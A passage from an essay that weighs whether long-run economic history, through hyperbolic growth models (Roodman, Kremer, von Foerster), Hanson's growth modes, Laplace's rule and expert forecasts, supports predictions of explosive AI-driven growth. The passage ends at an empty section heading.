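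A technology can also harm a country that doesn't own it. British mills took much of India's textile trade in the nineteenth century, but estimates of India's output are too rough to show whether this caused a sharp fall in the national total. Industrial technology also produced weapons that made the world wars far more destructive.

### One industrial revolution or many

Neither steam, railways, electricity nor ICT brought growth of 10 percent a year to a frontier economy. The largest measured contribution to annual growth was 1.5 percentage points. But four cases are weak evidence against the possibility that a new technology occasionally produces such a boom. If we treat the four as separate cases and each had an even chance of producing one, there would still have been a 6 percent chance of seeing none.

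Counting more inventions as general-purpose technologies makes the evidence against booms look stronger. David and Wright cite other researchers who include waterwheels, cars, lasers, the internet, mass production and chemical engineering. If each technology had a 20 percent chance of causing a boom, the chance of seeing none in twelve separate cases would be about 7 percent. But David and Wright doubt that history has been long enough for so many separate revolutions, and some of the items are plainly connected. Mass production, for example, worked much better with electric motors. Counting connected inventions separately makes extreme booms look less likely than the evidence justifies.

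Industrialisation can also be treated as a single event. Growth in income per person rose roughly tenfold, from about 0.2 percent a year in England before 1700 to about 2 percent at the frontier after 1870. Another tenfold increase would bring growth to 20 percent a year. This reference class contains one success and no failures, so it shows that the growth rate can change greatly but not how often this happens. The change also took about two centuries, so it offers no precedent for a jump from 2 to 20 percent within a decade, which would require AI to shorten the process.

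In *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, Ye, Tol and Wang (2026) illustrate how much a growth forecast depends on the choice of historical comparison. In their model, GDP per person grows by 1.8 percent a year in 2100 without AI, by about 2.1 percent if AI resembles ICT, and by 4.1 percent if it resembles an industrial revolution. They describe the last figure as consistent with past industrial revolutions. That is fair if it refers to the growth rate doubling, but 4.1 percent is about twice the rate at which British output per hour grew in its best period before 1914. Even this rate, from their most optimistic comparison with the past, is far below 15 percent a year.

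## Has world growth been speeding up for ten thousand years?

Some researchers see the industrial revolution as the latest part of a much longer acceleration that began with farming, although British data make it look like a single, gradual change. Rough estimates of gross world product (GWP) seem to support these researchers, since world output took thousands of years to double in the Stone Age and only 19 years between 2000 and 2019. If growth has always risen with the size of the economy, the steady growth of the past 150 years is the exception, and a return to the older pattern would bring explosive growth within decades. But the estimates for most of the past ten thousand years are little better than guesses, and world growth has not sped up since the early 1970s.

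### Hyperbolic growth

An economy grows exponentially when its growth rate stays the same. In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises as the economy gets bigger:

growth rate = s × Y^B

Here Y is output, s sets the overall pace, and B measures how strongly the growth rate responds to output. Growth is exponential if B is 0, while doubling output doubles the growth rate if B is 1. With B at 0.55, Roodman's estimate for GWP, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46 percent (2^0.55 = 1.46). An economy growing at 3 percent a year would grow at 4.4 percent once it had doubled, and at 6.4 percent once it had doubled again.

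Each doubling takes about a third less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. The number of years left until output becomes infinite is

1 / (B × current growth rate)

Under the equation, the economy becomes infinite about 61 years after growth reaches 3 percent and about 26 years after it reaches 7 percent. Growth passes 30 percent about six years before that date. No economy can become infinite, so the date only shows how soon growth would explode if the equation kept holding.

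In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer gave the best-known explanation for hyperbolic growth. More people have more ideas, those ideas raise output, and in a poor farming society higher output feeds more people, who then have more ideas. One idea can raise output across a whole society because any number of farmers can copy a better way of ploughing, whereas a field can feed only so many families.

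Kremer's simplest version assumes that technology improves at a rate proportional to the number of people, and that population always grows until income per person falls back to subsistence, as in Malthus's model. If landowners receive half of all income, a 1 percent improvement in technology supports 2 percent more people. Twice as many people produce improvements twice as fast, so the population growth rate also doubles, and B is 1. Kremer fitted the equation to estimates of world population over a million years and, as Roodman reports, found values of B between 1.03 and 1.22.

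Kremer also looked at regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. By 1500 the largest region, Eurasia and Africa, had the densest population and the best technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. The people of tiny Flinders Island had died out. The theory predicts this pattern, but there are only five cases, and Eurasia also had more plants and animals suited to farming.

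### The doomsday curve of 1960

In 1960, long before Kremer, the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published a hyperbola fitted to about two dozen estimates of world population since the time of Christ. The curve reached infinity in late 2026, with a margin of error of five and a half years, and they gave the date as Friday 13 November. Futility Closet's *No Vacancy* (2007) describes the date as a joke with a serious point, that the population's doubling time had been shrinking towards zero and something had to change.

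Their reasoning resembled Kremer's. They argued that a larger human population might grow faster because people can communicate and cooperate, whereas fruit flies in a bottle compete for food and so multiply more slowly as their numbers rise. The fitted value of B was about 1, and the curve was typically within 7 percent of the historical estimates. They calculated that Napoleon could have predicted the date to within 30 years, and Charlemagne to within 300.

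The table compares their curve with the population figures in Roodman's dataset, in billions of people.

| Year | Curve | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1973 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| 2019 | 24.8 | 7.6 |

The pattern broke in the late 1960s. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) notes that world population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and then fell by half. Population stayed close to the curve for another 25 years only because it had previously grown faster than the curve required. Futility Closet reports that it was on track through 1973, and *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, by the mathematician Willms, puts it still above the curve in 1994, halfway to the predicted date.

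On 13 November 2026 the world had about 8.3 billion people, and the population was growing by less than 1 percent a year. The margin of error had measured how precisely the data fixed the predicted date if the curve continued. It did not account for the possibility that people would choose to have fewer children as they grew richer, which is what happened.

This broke one link in Kremer's loop, because higher output no longer led to more people. But output can keep accelerating without faster population growth if richer societies invest more in machines, education and research. Later researchers have therefore focused more on GWP.

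### Roodman's random-growth model

Roodman's model is the most careful attempt to fit a hyperbola to GWP. He posted the paper to a preprint server in May 2026, but the text dates from June 2020 and the data end in 2019, so it doesn't cover the pandemic or recent AI.

Earlier researchers mostly drew a smooth curve and treated any difference between the curve and the data as error. But if growth depends on size, a plague or an invention changes the size of the economy and therefore all its later growth. Roodman builds this into the equation. Over a very short time dt, output changes by

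dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)·dt + σ·√(Y·Y^(1+B))·dW

The first term is hyperbolic growth, which comes from investing part of output in people, tools and ideas. The second, with δ, is a steady gain or loss, such as forgotten knowledge. The last term is a random shock, where dW is a draw from a bell curve centred on zero and σ sets how large the shocks are.

Roodman chose this form of randomness because it turns the equation into one that financial economists use for interest rates, and they know the exact distribution of its outcomes at any later date. This let him search for the values of s, B, δ and σ that make the historical record most probable. But B also affects the size of the shocks, so the model's estimate of how random history has been may be wrong.

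For GWP since 10,000 BCE, he estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Exponential growth, with B at 0, fits far worse. He then simulated 10,000 alternative histories, each starting from the estimated GWP of 10,000 BCE, $1.6 billion at 1990 prices. In a smaller set of 20 simulations, one economy explodes by 3000 BCE, while others still have not by 5000 CE. Actual GWP mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations.

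In simulations starting from 2019, the median explosion comes in 2047, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 16 years on either side. Roodman had hoped that adding randomness would make an explosion possible but not inevitable, but the model puts the chance that one never happens at about 1 in 10^69. That figure assumes the equation is right, so it is not a realistic estimate of the probability.

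The date also depends on which data he uses.

| Data | B | Median explosion year |
|---|---|---|
| From 10,000 BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| From 10,000 BCE, every year after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| From 1 million BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| From 1 million BCE, every year after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |

Roodman prefers one figure per decade because output tends to return to its trend after a good or bad year, which could make B look too low in yearly data. He also prefers to start in 10,000 BCE, partly because ideas probably spread very differently before people had language. Both choices are reasonable, but together they bring the date forward by 13 years compared with the million-year series and yearly data. They affect the model's account of the past even more. An economy starting in 10,000 BCE has a 15 percent chance of never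 exploding with yearly data after 1950, but less than a one-in-a-billion chance with one figure per decade.

When he fits the model to world population alone, the median explosion date moves to 2175. For income per person it is 2028, but the fit is poor because income per person hardly changed for thousands of years and then shot up, a pattern that is hard to reproduce with a single smooth process.

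### Why most growth models don't explode

Roodman's main theoretical argument is that accelerating growth is easier to explain than steady growth. He illustrates this with an economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology and produces one unit of output.

1. Over a generation, people reinvest enough to double all four. Twice the labour, capital and skills would double output, and twice the technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4.
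2. Output is now four times as large, so it pays for four times as much investment. Each input grows by four units, from 2 to 6, and output rises to 36.
3. Each input then grows by 36 units, to 42, and output rises to 1,764.

Output has grown 4-fold, then 9-fold, then 49-fold. The standard growth model, which the economist Robert Solow developed in the 1950s, produces steady growth instead because it assumes that technology and the workforce grow at fixed rates however rich the economy becomes. Roodman finds that if output affects every input, the economy almost always either explodes or shrinks towards nothing. It can explode even if new ideas become much harder to find, because a richer economy can spend much more on looking for them.

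Davidson argues that growth theory can explain both the long acceleration and the recent steady growth once it includes the demographic transition, the move to smaller families as countries grow richer. For most of history, higher output led to more people, but in rich countries that link broke around the end of the nineteenth century. If ideas also become harder to find, a steadily growing number of researchers is enough to keep income growing at a constant rate, but not to speed up that growth.

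This is a strong objection to extending Roodman's curve into the future. The curve describes a world in which output creates more workers and inventors, and we no longer live in that world. Davidson thinks advanced AI could restore the link, because a richer economy could build more AI systems to do research. But the growth explosion would then depend on AI, and the historical curve can't show when AI will be good enough to do that research.

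Roodman reads the explosion to infinite output as a sign that growth is unstable, not as a forecast. A variant of his model shows that the instability could also lead to collapse. In it, natural resources renew by 0.1 percent a year, but economic activity uses them up. Resources build up slowly at first, which brings the explosion forward by about a thousand years. Once output takes off, resources are used up much faster than they renew, and output falls to zero.

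The people in this simulation never respond to shrinking supplies by saving resources, finding substitutes or passing laws. Roodman also chose the depletion rate rather than estimating it from data. The variant therefore shows that accelerating growth can end in a crash, but it gives no evidence about how likely one is.

### Where the model fails

If the model were right, its forecast errors would be random. Roodman tested this by fitting the model to the data before each date and then forecasting output at that date. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the forecasts, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th, so growth during the industrial revolution was faster than the earlier pattern implied. Since 1960, growth has fallen further and further short of the forecasts, and all four observations from 1990 to 2019 were low in the forecast range.

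To show the problem, the last column below applies the fitted equation, with Roodman's preferred values and no shocks, to the typical size of the world economy in each period (the geometric mean of output at the start and end).

| Period | Estimated GWP growth per year | Growth from the equation |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 0.005% | 0.02% |
| 5000 BCE–1 CE | 0.07% | 0.06% |
| 1–1000 | 0.04% | 0.18% |
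| 1000–1500 | 0.17% | 0.26% |
| 1500–1820 | 0.31% | 0.43% |
| 1820–1913 | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| 1913–1950 | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| 1950–1973 | 4.9% | 2.3% |
| 1973–2000 | 3.1% | 3.9% |
| 2000–2019 | 3.7% | 6.1% |

With only a few parameters, the equation captures the rise from almost no growth to several percent a year. But it is often wrong by a factor of about two, and the errors persist for long stretches. Errors of that size look small on a chart where output rises by nearly five powers of ten, yet they are large enough to change a 30-year forecast from ordinary growth to explosive growth.

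Davidson notes that the model's median forecast for growth in 2020 was 7 percent, even with data through 2019. The pandemic made 2020 an unfair test, but growth in the preceding years had been only about half that. The forecast is so high because the equation calculates growth from the size of the economy, without using recent growth rates. Putting GWP of $73.6 trillion into the equation gives growth of 7 percent, and projected GWP then becomes infinite in about 26 years.

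Correcting the original model's starting growth rate, while keeping its hyperbolic pattern, delays the forecast of explosive growth by 30 to 70 years. The original model's median date for growth reaching 30 percent is 2043. When Davidson adjusted the model to start from 3.5 percent growth, roughly the recent world average, the date moved to about 2075. Starting from 2 percent, the rate in frontier economies, moved it to 2110 or later. He warns that these adjustments could go too far if recent decades have been unusually slow.

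The predicted date of the explosion has also moved later as data has been added. With Roodman's data up to 2000, the median explosion year is 2031, which was then 31 years away. Adding the next 19 years of data moves it to 2047, which was still 28 years away in 2019.

The result is worse with the economist Brad De Long's older GWP estimates. Fitted to those up to 2000, the model gives a median explosion year of 2022, but world output grew by only 3 to 4 percent that year. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* also uses De Long's estimates and finds that growth rose roughly in line with the size of the economy for most of history, but fell far behind that trend in the last half-century.

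### A few separate growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) interprets the same history as a few long periods of steady growth, each much faster than the one before. His preferred model has three such periods.

| Growth mode | Doubling time of world output | Became the largest part of the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | About 2 million BCE |
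| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The growth modes overlap, because each new one starts as a tiny, fast-growing part of the economy and raises overall growth only once it has become large. Hanson estimates from the data how abruptly each transition happened. Farming replaced hunting quickly, probably because the two competed for land and labour. Industry replaced farming much more gradually, since better machines also improved farms.

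Hanson's model misses the data by 1.7 percent on average. The best hyperbola he could fit misses by 10 percent and reaches infinity in 2004. The comparison favors his model because it has about eight adjustable parameters, while a simple hyperbola has two or three. A more flexible curve will nearly always fit past data better, even if it is no better at forecasting.

Output grew about 250 times faster under farming than under hunting, and about 140 times faster under industry than under farming. If a fourth mode of growth brought a similar jump, world output would double every one to two weeks. Hanson estimated when this might happen by assuming that industry would last for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming had. This gives 1976 or 1996, both of which had passed when he revised the paper in May 2000. His simpler model, which adds four exponential curves, gives dates that include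 1963, 2032 and 2066. Hanson's abstract says that the record only "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century.

Even "weakly" may be too strong. Two past transitions are too few to show a pattern in their timing or size, and the estimated speed of the industrial mode looks wrong. Doubling every 6.3 years requires growth of nearly 12 percent a year, which the world has never come close to. Hanson's explanation is that the shift to industry is only about half complete. If so, world growth should be climbing towards 12 percent, but it has been slower since 1973 than in the two decades before.

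Some of Hanson's earliest data are also doubtful. He assumed a population of half a million around 750,000 BCE, based on a 1984 calculation. Roodman found that the land area and population density in that calculation give 9.65 million. When Roodman wrote to the anthropologist who had made it, the anthropologist readily accepted that there was probably a mistake.

### How good are the ancient figures?

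No one measured world output in ancient times, so Roodman multiplies estimates of population by estimates of income per person. He assumes that people lived on $400 a year at 1990 prices in 10,000 BCE, uses Angus Maddison's figures for the years 1, 1000 and 1500, and fills the gaps by assuming that income per person rose and fell with population. This last assumption fails in some periods. After the Black Death, for example, income per person rose in much of Europe, but in Roodman's series world income per person falls between 1300 and 1400 because the population shrank.

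The population figures come mostly from an atlas that Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. They drew on ancient censuses and on how many people each kind of farming could feed. Roodman quotes their assurance that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Other historians' figures usually agree to within 30 percent, but historians often copied or adjusted one another's estimates, so this agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it would be if the estimates were independent.

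Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, found very little support for hyperbolic growth before the modern era. He traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in a book from decades earlier. Most of the other datasets he examined, including archaeological ones, don't clearly show growth accelerating, and the best ones are slightly at odds with it. He thinks a single jump in growth around the industrial revolution fits the data at least as well as hyperbolic growth does.

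The evidence for an ancient acceleration depends heavily on the population estimate for 1 CE. In Roodman's data, the world had 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, 168 million in 1 CE and 438 million in 1500. Population grew by 0.037 percent a year before 1 CE and by 0.064 percent a year afterwards, which looks like acceleration. But if the true population in 1 CE was 50 percent larger, at 252 million, growth was 0.041 percent before and 0.037 percent after, and the acceleration disappears. The researchers who maintain one widely used population database put the uncertainty for that year at 75 percent in either direction.

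Roodman tested how much errors in the ancient data matter. Dividing the earliest GWP figures by 2.7, with smaller corrections for later ones, moves the median explosion date from 2047 to 2050, and multiplying them by 2.7 moves it to 2043. But this test shifts all the early figures in the same direction, so it doesn't cover the error that would create a false acceleration, where the figure for one important date is wrong and those for neighbouring dates are right.

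Garfinkel's tests are also limited, because he mainly examines whether the growth rate rose in proportion to output (B = 1), while any B above 0 implies infinite output in a finite time. Using population data up to 1700, he estimated that B was between about −0.2 and 0.5. This range includes steady exponential growth (B = 0) and comes close to Roodman's estimate of 0.55. So even if the figures are taken at face value, the record before the industrial revolution is too poor to settle whether growth was speeding up.

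In a reply to Garfinkel, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agrees that the data for 1 to 1500 are mostly unreliable, but thinks continuous acceleration is still the better guess. It needs fewer assumptions than a series of separate jumps. Growth also kept rising after 1500, when the data are better. Three steady growth rates can't reproduce that rise, but a single transition lasting several centuries could. Potatoes and maize from the Americas also gave the population of Europe, Asia and Africa a one-time boost in this period.

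Garfinkel's more basic objection is that Roodman's main statistical test doesn't compare hyperbolic growth with the serious alternative, which is that the growth rate jumped once or a few times. Roodman mostly compares hyperbolic growth with a constant growth rate throughout history. He decisively rejects the constant rate, but hardly anyone believes that growth was the same in the Stone Age and the twentieth century.

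### Does it matter which account is right?

Holden Karnofsky has used the long acceleration to argue that this could be the most important century in history. In his reply to Garfinkel, Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, he says he still thinks accelerating growth is a reasonable, though ambiguous, fit to the data. If that were wrong, he would turn to something like Hanson's growth modes, which also allow for explosive growth this century. He accepts that this would weaken his case somewhat, because growth modes need not follow a regular pattern.

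Cold Takes also separates the historical evidence from the theoretical argument about AI. Most growth models imply that growth would explode if machines could do all research and production, whatever growth was like in 10,000 BCE. The past acceleration is only supporting evidence for those models. Karnofsky uses it mainly to answer people who say that explosive growth would break a long record of steady growth and so needs extraordinary proof. He thinks a history of separate jumps would serve almost as well here as continuous acceleration.

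He is right about that limited point. Even on Garfinkel's account, world growth rose from a small fraction of 1 percent a year to several percent, so the steady growth of the past 150 years is not a law of nature. The reply gives weaker support for a specific date. Roodman's curve gives 2047 only if growth still follows it, and the curve has been wrong in the same direction for decades. The dates from Hanson's preferred model have passed, and those from his simpler model span more than a century. If growth has jumped only once, there is no interval between jumps to use in estimating when the next one will come.

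## Can history give odds for growth that has never been seen?

Curves fitted to ten thousand years of output can't reliably predict when growth will next accelerate. A simpler method is to count past accelerations and work out how often they happen. But world output has never grown by 15 percent in a year, let alone 30, so a forecaster has to count some broader kind of event and decide how to measure the time in which it could have happened. Depending on those two choices, the same facts can give a probability as low as 1 percent or as high as about a third.

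### Two accelerations and two clocks

Roodman writes that world growth has accelerated markedly at least twice in the last 10,000 years, in the agricultural and industrial revolutions. If such accelerations happen at random and at a constant rate, and the next one would bring explosive growth, then the chance of at least one more in a given period, and so of explosive growth, is 1 − e^(−λ), where λ is the expected number of accelerations in that period.

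- By the calendar, there were two events in 12,000 years. The next 75 years should bring 2 × 75 / 12,000 = 0.0125 events, which gives a chance of about 1 percent.
- By the size of the economy, there were two events in about 15.5 doublings of GWP. If the world grows by 3 percent a year, the next 75 years will bring 3.2 doublings and 2 × 3.2 / 15.5 = 0.41 events, which gives a chance of about 34 percent.

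These estimates are only illustrative, and every assumption behind them is open to doubt. If the world economy grows by 1.5 percent a year, the estimate by doublings falls to 19 percent. The 12,000-year period also begins at about the time of the agricultural revolution, which inflates the count of events. Leaving that revolution out roughly halves both estimates, to 0.6 percent by calendar years and 19 percent by doublings. Two events are also far too few to fix a rate. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.2 to 4.4 percent by calendar years and from 5 to more than 75 percent by doublings. These ranges don't overlap, so the choice between calendar years and doublings matters more than the statistical error in either estimate.

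Whether to measure time in years or in doublings of the economy depends on what causes growth to accelerate. Years make sense if the causes come from outside the economy, as when a warmer climate made farming easier after the last ice age. If growth accelerates because people and ideas accumulate, as in Kremer's theory, it makes sense to count doublings.

Measuring history in doublings of output instead of years also gives more weight to the recent past. Davidson compares the period since 1970, in which world growth has not sped up, with earlier pauses. Output grew only 1.7-fold during the 1,200-year pause from 200 BCE to 1000 CE, but 5.4-fold from 1970 to 2020. The recent pause is much shorter in years but about three times as long in doublings. Davidson takes this as a weak sign that something systematic has changed.

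### Laplace's rule

Instead of counting accelerations, a forecaster can count the years without one. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for this in the eighteenth century. If something has failed to happen in n trials, the chance that it happens at least once in the next m is

m / (n + m + 1)

World output has not grown by 15 percent in any of the 155 or so years since 1870. Laplace's rule of succession therefore gives a chance of 75 / 231, or about 32 percent, of at least one such year in the next 75.

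Laplace's rule assumes that every year has the same unknown chance, p, of such growth. It also needs a prior, a view of how likely each value of p is before looking at the data. Laplace used a uniform prior, which treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Someone with that prior in 1870 would have given even odds that world growth would reach 15 percent in more than half of all future years. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative among statisticians, puts more weight on values near 0 and 1 and reduces the answer to about 18 percent.

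A forecaster need not stop there. In the table, the prior is proportional to p^(a−1), so lowering a puts more weight on very small chances.

| a | Chance in the next year | Chance in the next 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (uniform) | 0.6% | 32% |
| 0.5 (close to Jeffreys) | 0.3% | 18% |
| 0.1 | 0.06% | 4% |
| 0.01 | 0.006% | 0.4% |

The last row describes someone who, in 1870, would have put the chance of 15 percent growth in the following year at 1 percent. This person takes the possibility seriously, but their estimate leads to odds 80 times lower than Laplace's.

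The estimate depends mostly on the prior because 155 uneventful years are compatible with any small value of p. They are good evidence against a yearly chance above 2 percent. But such a run would be 86 percent likely if the yearly chance were 1 in 1,000, and almost certain if it were 1 in a million. The data therefore provide little evidence for one value over the other, although the first implies a 7 percent chance over the next 75 years and the second less than 0.01 percent.

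Laplace's rule also does not account for what the event is. World output has never grown by 300 percent in a year or fallen by 90 percent, so the rule gives each of these a 32 percent chance too. If the count starts 12,000 years ago instead of in 1870, all these figures drop to 0.6 percent. The rule is still a fair answer to the claim that 150 years of steady growth, taken alone, make a boom a one-in-a-million event, but it is no basis for expecting a boom.

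### The argument from ignorance

In what Davidson calls the ignorance story, economists don't really know why growth rose so much over ten thousand years, or why it has been so steady in rich countries since. They should therefore neither expect explosive growth nor rule it out. To rule it out, they would have to be confident that good enough AI won't arrive this century, or reject all the growth models in which such AI causes explosive growth. They can't justify rejecting all those models if they say they don't understand growth.

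Davidson responds to the usual objection, that 30 percent growth lies far outside anything on record, by arguing that the same reasoning would have failed more than once in the past. On Roodman's figures, world growth first passed 0.03 percent a year in about 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent in about 1400 and 3 percent soon after 1900. An economist in 1750 who trusted the observed range would have ruled out twentieth-century growth. Davidson thinks the argument also holds if growth rose in a few separate steps. Perhaps nobody can picture what would cause another step, but people in 1600 could not have pictured industrial production either.

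The economist Benjamin Jones, who reviewed Davidson's work, thinks 30 percent growth very unlikely and objects to using ratios to project growth. A rise from 0.3 to 3 percent is tenfold, and another tenfold rise would give 30 percent. But growth may have been 0.03 percent, or zero, for long periods. The past increase would then be a hundredfold or infinite, and the same reasoning would make growth of 300 percent, or infinite growth, seem possible. The increase in percentage points is about 3 in each case, so Jones thinks history shows only that growth can rise by about 3 points.

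Davidson replied that an economist in 1600 could have used the same argument to dismiss growth of 3 percent, because until then growth had risen by only 0.3 percentage points. He also suggested counting only growth rates that lasted for several doublings of output, which would exclude the near-zero rates that make the ratio extremely large.

The historical record alone can't settle this argument. A rise in growth from 3 to 30 percent would be about nine times as large as all earlier increases combined when measured in percentage points, but as a ratio it would be tenfold, the same as the last increase. As with the two clocks, a forecaster needs a theory of growth to choose between the scales.

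Jones also notes that after 25 years of 30 percent growth, people would be about 700 times richer. He estimates that Americans are now about 100 times richer than people on the edge of starvation, so one generation would have to achieve several times the material progress of all human history. Davidson answered that some people already consume $1 million worth of goods and services a year, about 100 times the world average. Giving everyone the same would take 18 years of 30 percent growth and wouldn't require products that nobody has thought of. Davidson's comparison makes such growth easier to imagine, but the very rich spend part of their money on land in desirable places and other people's time, and nobody can supply a hundred times as much of either.

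Timing is a bigger weakness. Davidson's examples show that growth eventually leaves its observed range, but at most points in history it stayed within that range for the next 75 years. He accepts that a tenfold rise in growth by 2100 would be faster than any before, but argues that the time needed has shrunk, since the rise to 0.3 percent took about 6,000 years and the rise to 3 percent took about 500. Those are only two intervals, and the first depends on the least reliable data in the series.

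Ignorance doesn't give us odds either, because the answer depends on how we divide up the possibilities. Treating "explosive" and "not explosive" growth as equally likely gives an explosion a 50 percent chance, while treating collapse, stagnation, steady growth, a modest acceleration and an explosion as equally likely gives it 20 percent. Davidson instead bases his odds on a judgement about AI. He multiplies a chance of more than 30 percent that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a chance of more than a third that explosive growth follows. This gives more than 10 percent by 2100, though in an appendix he puts it at about 30 percent. The argument from ignorance is a good reason not to dismiss such a figure before examining it, but the figure depends on the case for AI.

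### What formal forecasts look like

Economists who estimate probabilities for growth over a century or more mostly do so for climate policy, because emissions and climate damage depend on how rich people become. *Long-Term Projections of the World Economy* (Liu and McKibbin, 2025) finds that existing studies generally project that growth in world GDP per person will keep slowing. Three projects have produced full probability distributions for long-run growth.

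*Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth* (Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus, 2018) relied largely on a survey of experts. *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics* (Müller, Stock and Watson, 2019) fitted a statistical model to data for 113 countries from 1900 to 2017. *The Social Cost of Carbon* (Rennert, Prest and colleagues, 2021), written for the research institute Resources for the Future, combined that model with interviews of ten growth economists, including Daron Acemoglu, Robert Gordon and Lant Pritchett.

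| Forecast | Average growth per person in | Middle estimate | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christensen and colleagues | The world, 2010–2100 | 2.1% a year | Standard deviation of 1.1 points |
| Müller and colleagues | The world, next 100 years | 2.0% a year | 67% interval: 1.1 to 3.0% |
| Rennert and colleagues, interviews only | The OECD, to 2300 | For most experts, below the past century's rate | 98% interval: −0.6 to 4.4% |

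These ranges are wider than they look, because growth compounds. If the first distribution is a normal curve, its 95 percent interval runs from a world slightly poorer in 2100 than in 2010 to one more than 40 times richer. But all three give almost no probability to decades of double-digit growth, in each case more because of the method than because of evidence about extremes.

The first forecast has thin tails because of the curve the researchers chose. *Expert Survey on Long-Run Economic Growth* (Christensen 2015), a set of slides from an early stage of the project, summarises the forecast as a normal distribution. Davidson notes that the survey didn't ask about outcomes the experts thought less than 10 percent likely. The experts rated their expertise at 6 out of 10 on average. They saw growth figures for the twentieth century but nothing about the longer acceleration or AI.

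Davidson calculates that explosive growth would lie more than 25 standard deviations above the mean of such a forecast. That is true if growth averages 30 percent for the whole period, but a thin-tailed forecast of average growth is much weaker evidence against an explosion that starts late. If income per person grew by 2 percent a year until 2080 and by 30 percent a year from then to 2100, the average since 2010 would be 7.6 percent. An average that high is about five standard deviations above the median and has odds of roughly 1 in 4 million on a normal curve. If the explosion started in 2090, the average would be 4.8 percent, and the odds of an average at least that high would be about 0.7 percent.

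Müller and colleagues try to learn the spread from the data. They filter out ups and downs shorter than about 15 years, using a method similar to the one in *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Prediction* (Müller and Watson, 2016). After filtering, 118 years of common growth contain about as much information as 16 independent observations. That is enough to estimate average growth roughly, but not how far the trend itself can drift. Their estimate of that drift after seeing the data is almost the same as their prior. The forecast range widened when they moved the prior towards more drift and narrowed when they moved it towards less.

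In the model, growth can drift for decades but always returns towards a fixed long-run average. Davidson objects that this rules out an ever-rising growth rate from the start. Such a model would forecast a constant long-run average even if the data showed a clear acceleration.

Tests on past data can only partly answer that objection. They can show that a forecast range is too narrow for ordinary decades, but they can't check the odds of something that happened in none of those decades. Müller and colleagues made forecasts as if from 1977, 1987 and 1997. The first set was too optimistic about how countries would do relative to the common trend, and about half the countries landed in the lowest quarter of their predicted range. The later sets did reasonably well. Lunsford and West (2023) ran similar tests on long US series. For GDP per person and labour productivity, their best models gave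 ranges very close to the Social Security Administration's official projections, but for interest rates, most models gave ranges that were too narrow.

Rennert and colleagues, by contrast, thought the statistical model's tails were too fat. A few of its simulated futures had growth above 5 percent a year until 2300, which would make the average person more than 800,000 times richer, with an income of over $10 billion a year. They concluded that these extremes came from the model's assumptions rather than the data, and capped them. They based the caps on the interviews and on the fastest growth and decline any country has sustained. Over 50 years, the records are growth of 7.0 percent a year in Equatorial Guinea and a decline of 2.4 percent a year in the Democratic Republic of Congo.

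The caps changed less than 1 percent of the simulated values in each tail, so they hardly matter for the price of carbon. But they predetermine the odds of explosive growth. People disagree about whether future growth can go beyond the historical range, and this forecast assumes it can't, except as far as the ten experts allowed.

### Not knowing the spread

Müller and colleagues' difficulty with drift is an example of a general problem. Suppose growth follows a normal curve, but a forecaster has to estimate its width from 16 observations. The true curve could be narrower or wider than the estimate, so the forecaster has to average over many possible curves, and the wide ones contribute nearly all the extreme outcomes. With a standard neutral prior, the result is a Student's t distribution, which has fat tails. The chance of an outcome at least three standard deviations above the mean rises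 from 1 in 740 to about 1 in 190. At five standard deviations, it rises from 1 in 3.5 million to about 1 in 9,000.

In a 2009 article on climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman derived from this what he called the dismal theorem, which implies that people should give up nearly everything they have today to carry a little more into the future. Economists usually assume that an extra dollar is worth more to someone poorer. In a common version of this assumption, halving a person's consumption makes the extra dollar four times as valuable. Under a normal curve, deep collapses become unlikely so quickly that this hardly matters. Under a fat-tailed curve, the value of the extra dollar rises faster than the probability falls, so the expected value of saving for a catastrophe is infinite. Weitzman avoided the infinity by limiting how bad a catastrophe could be, but his result then depended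 heavily on the limit.

William Nordhaus replied that the theorem requires much more than a fat tail. The value of an extra dollar must also rise without limit as consumption approaches zero, and the probability of getting that close to zero must not fall too fast. Taken literally, those assumptions imply that people would pay almost any price to avoid the tiniest chance of total ruin, but people don't behave that way. If consumption has a floor, or if there is a limit to what people would pay to avoid disaster, the expected loss is finite and ordinary cost-benefit analysis works again.

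Nordhaus is right about the infinity. But his reply doesn't refute the first step of Weitzman's argument, which is that a forecaster who doesn't know the spread of outcomes should give extreme ones more weight than the best-fitting normal curve does.

If the growth rate follows a t distribution, the mean forecast of future GDP is infinite, however modest the median, because output compounds. So when a forecast has fat tails, the median and the chance of passing a stated threshold are more useful than the mean. In terms of welfare, a small chance of collapse can outweigh an equal chance of a boom, because a person who is already 100 times richer gains little from another dollar.

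### Tails in the world and tails in the forecast

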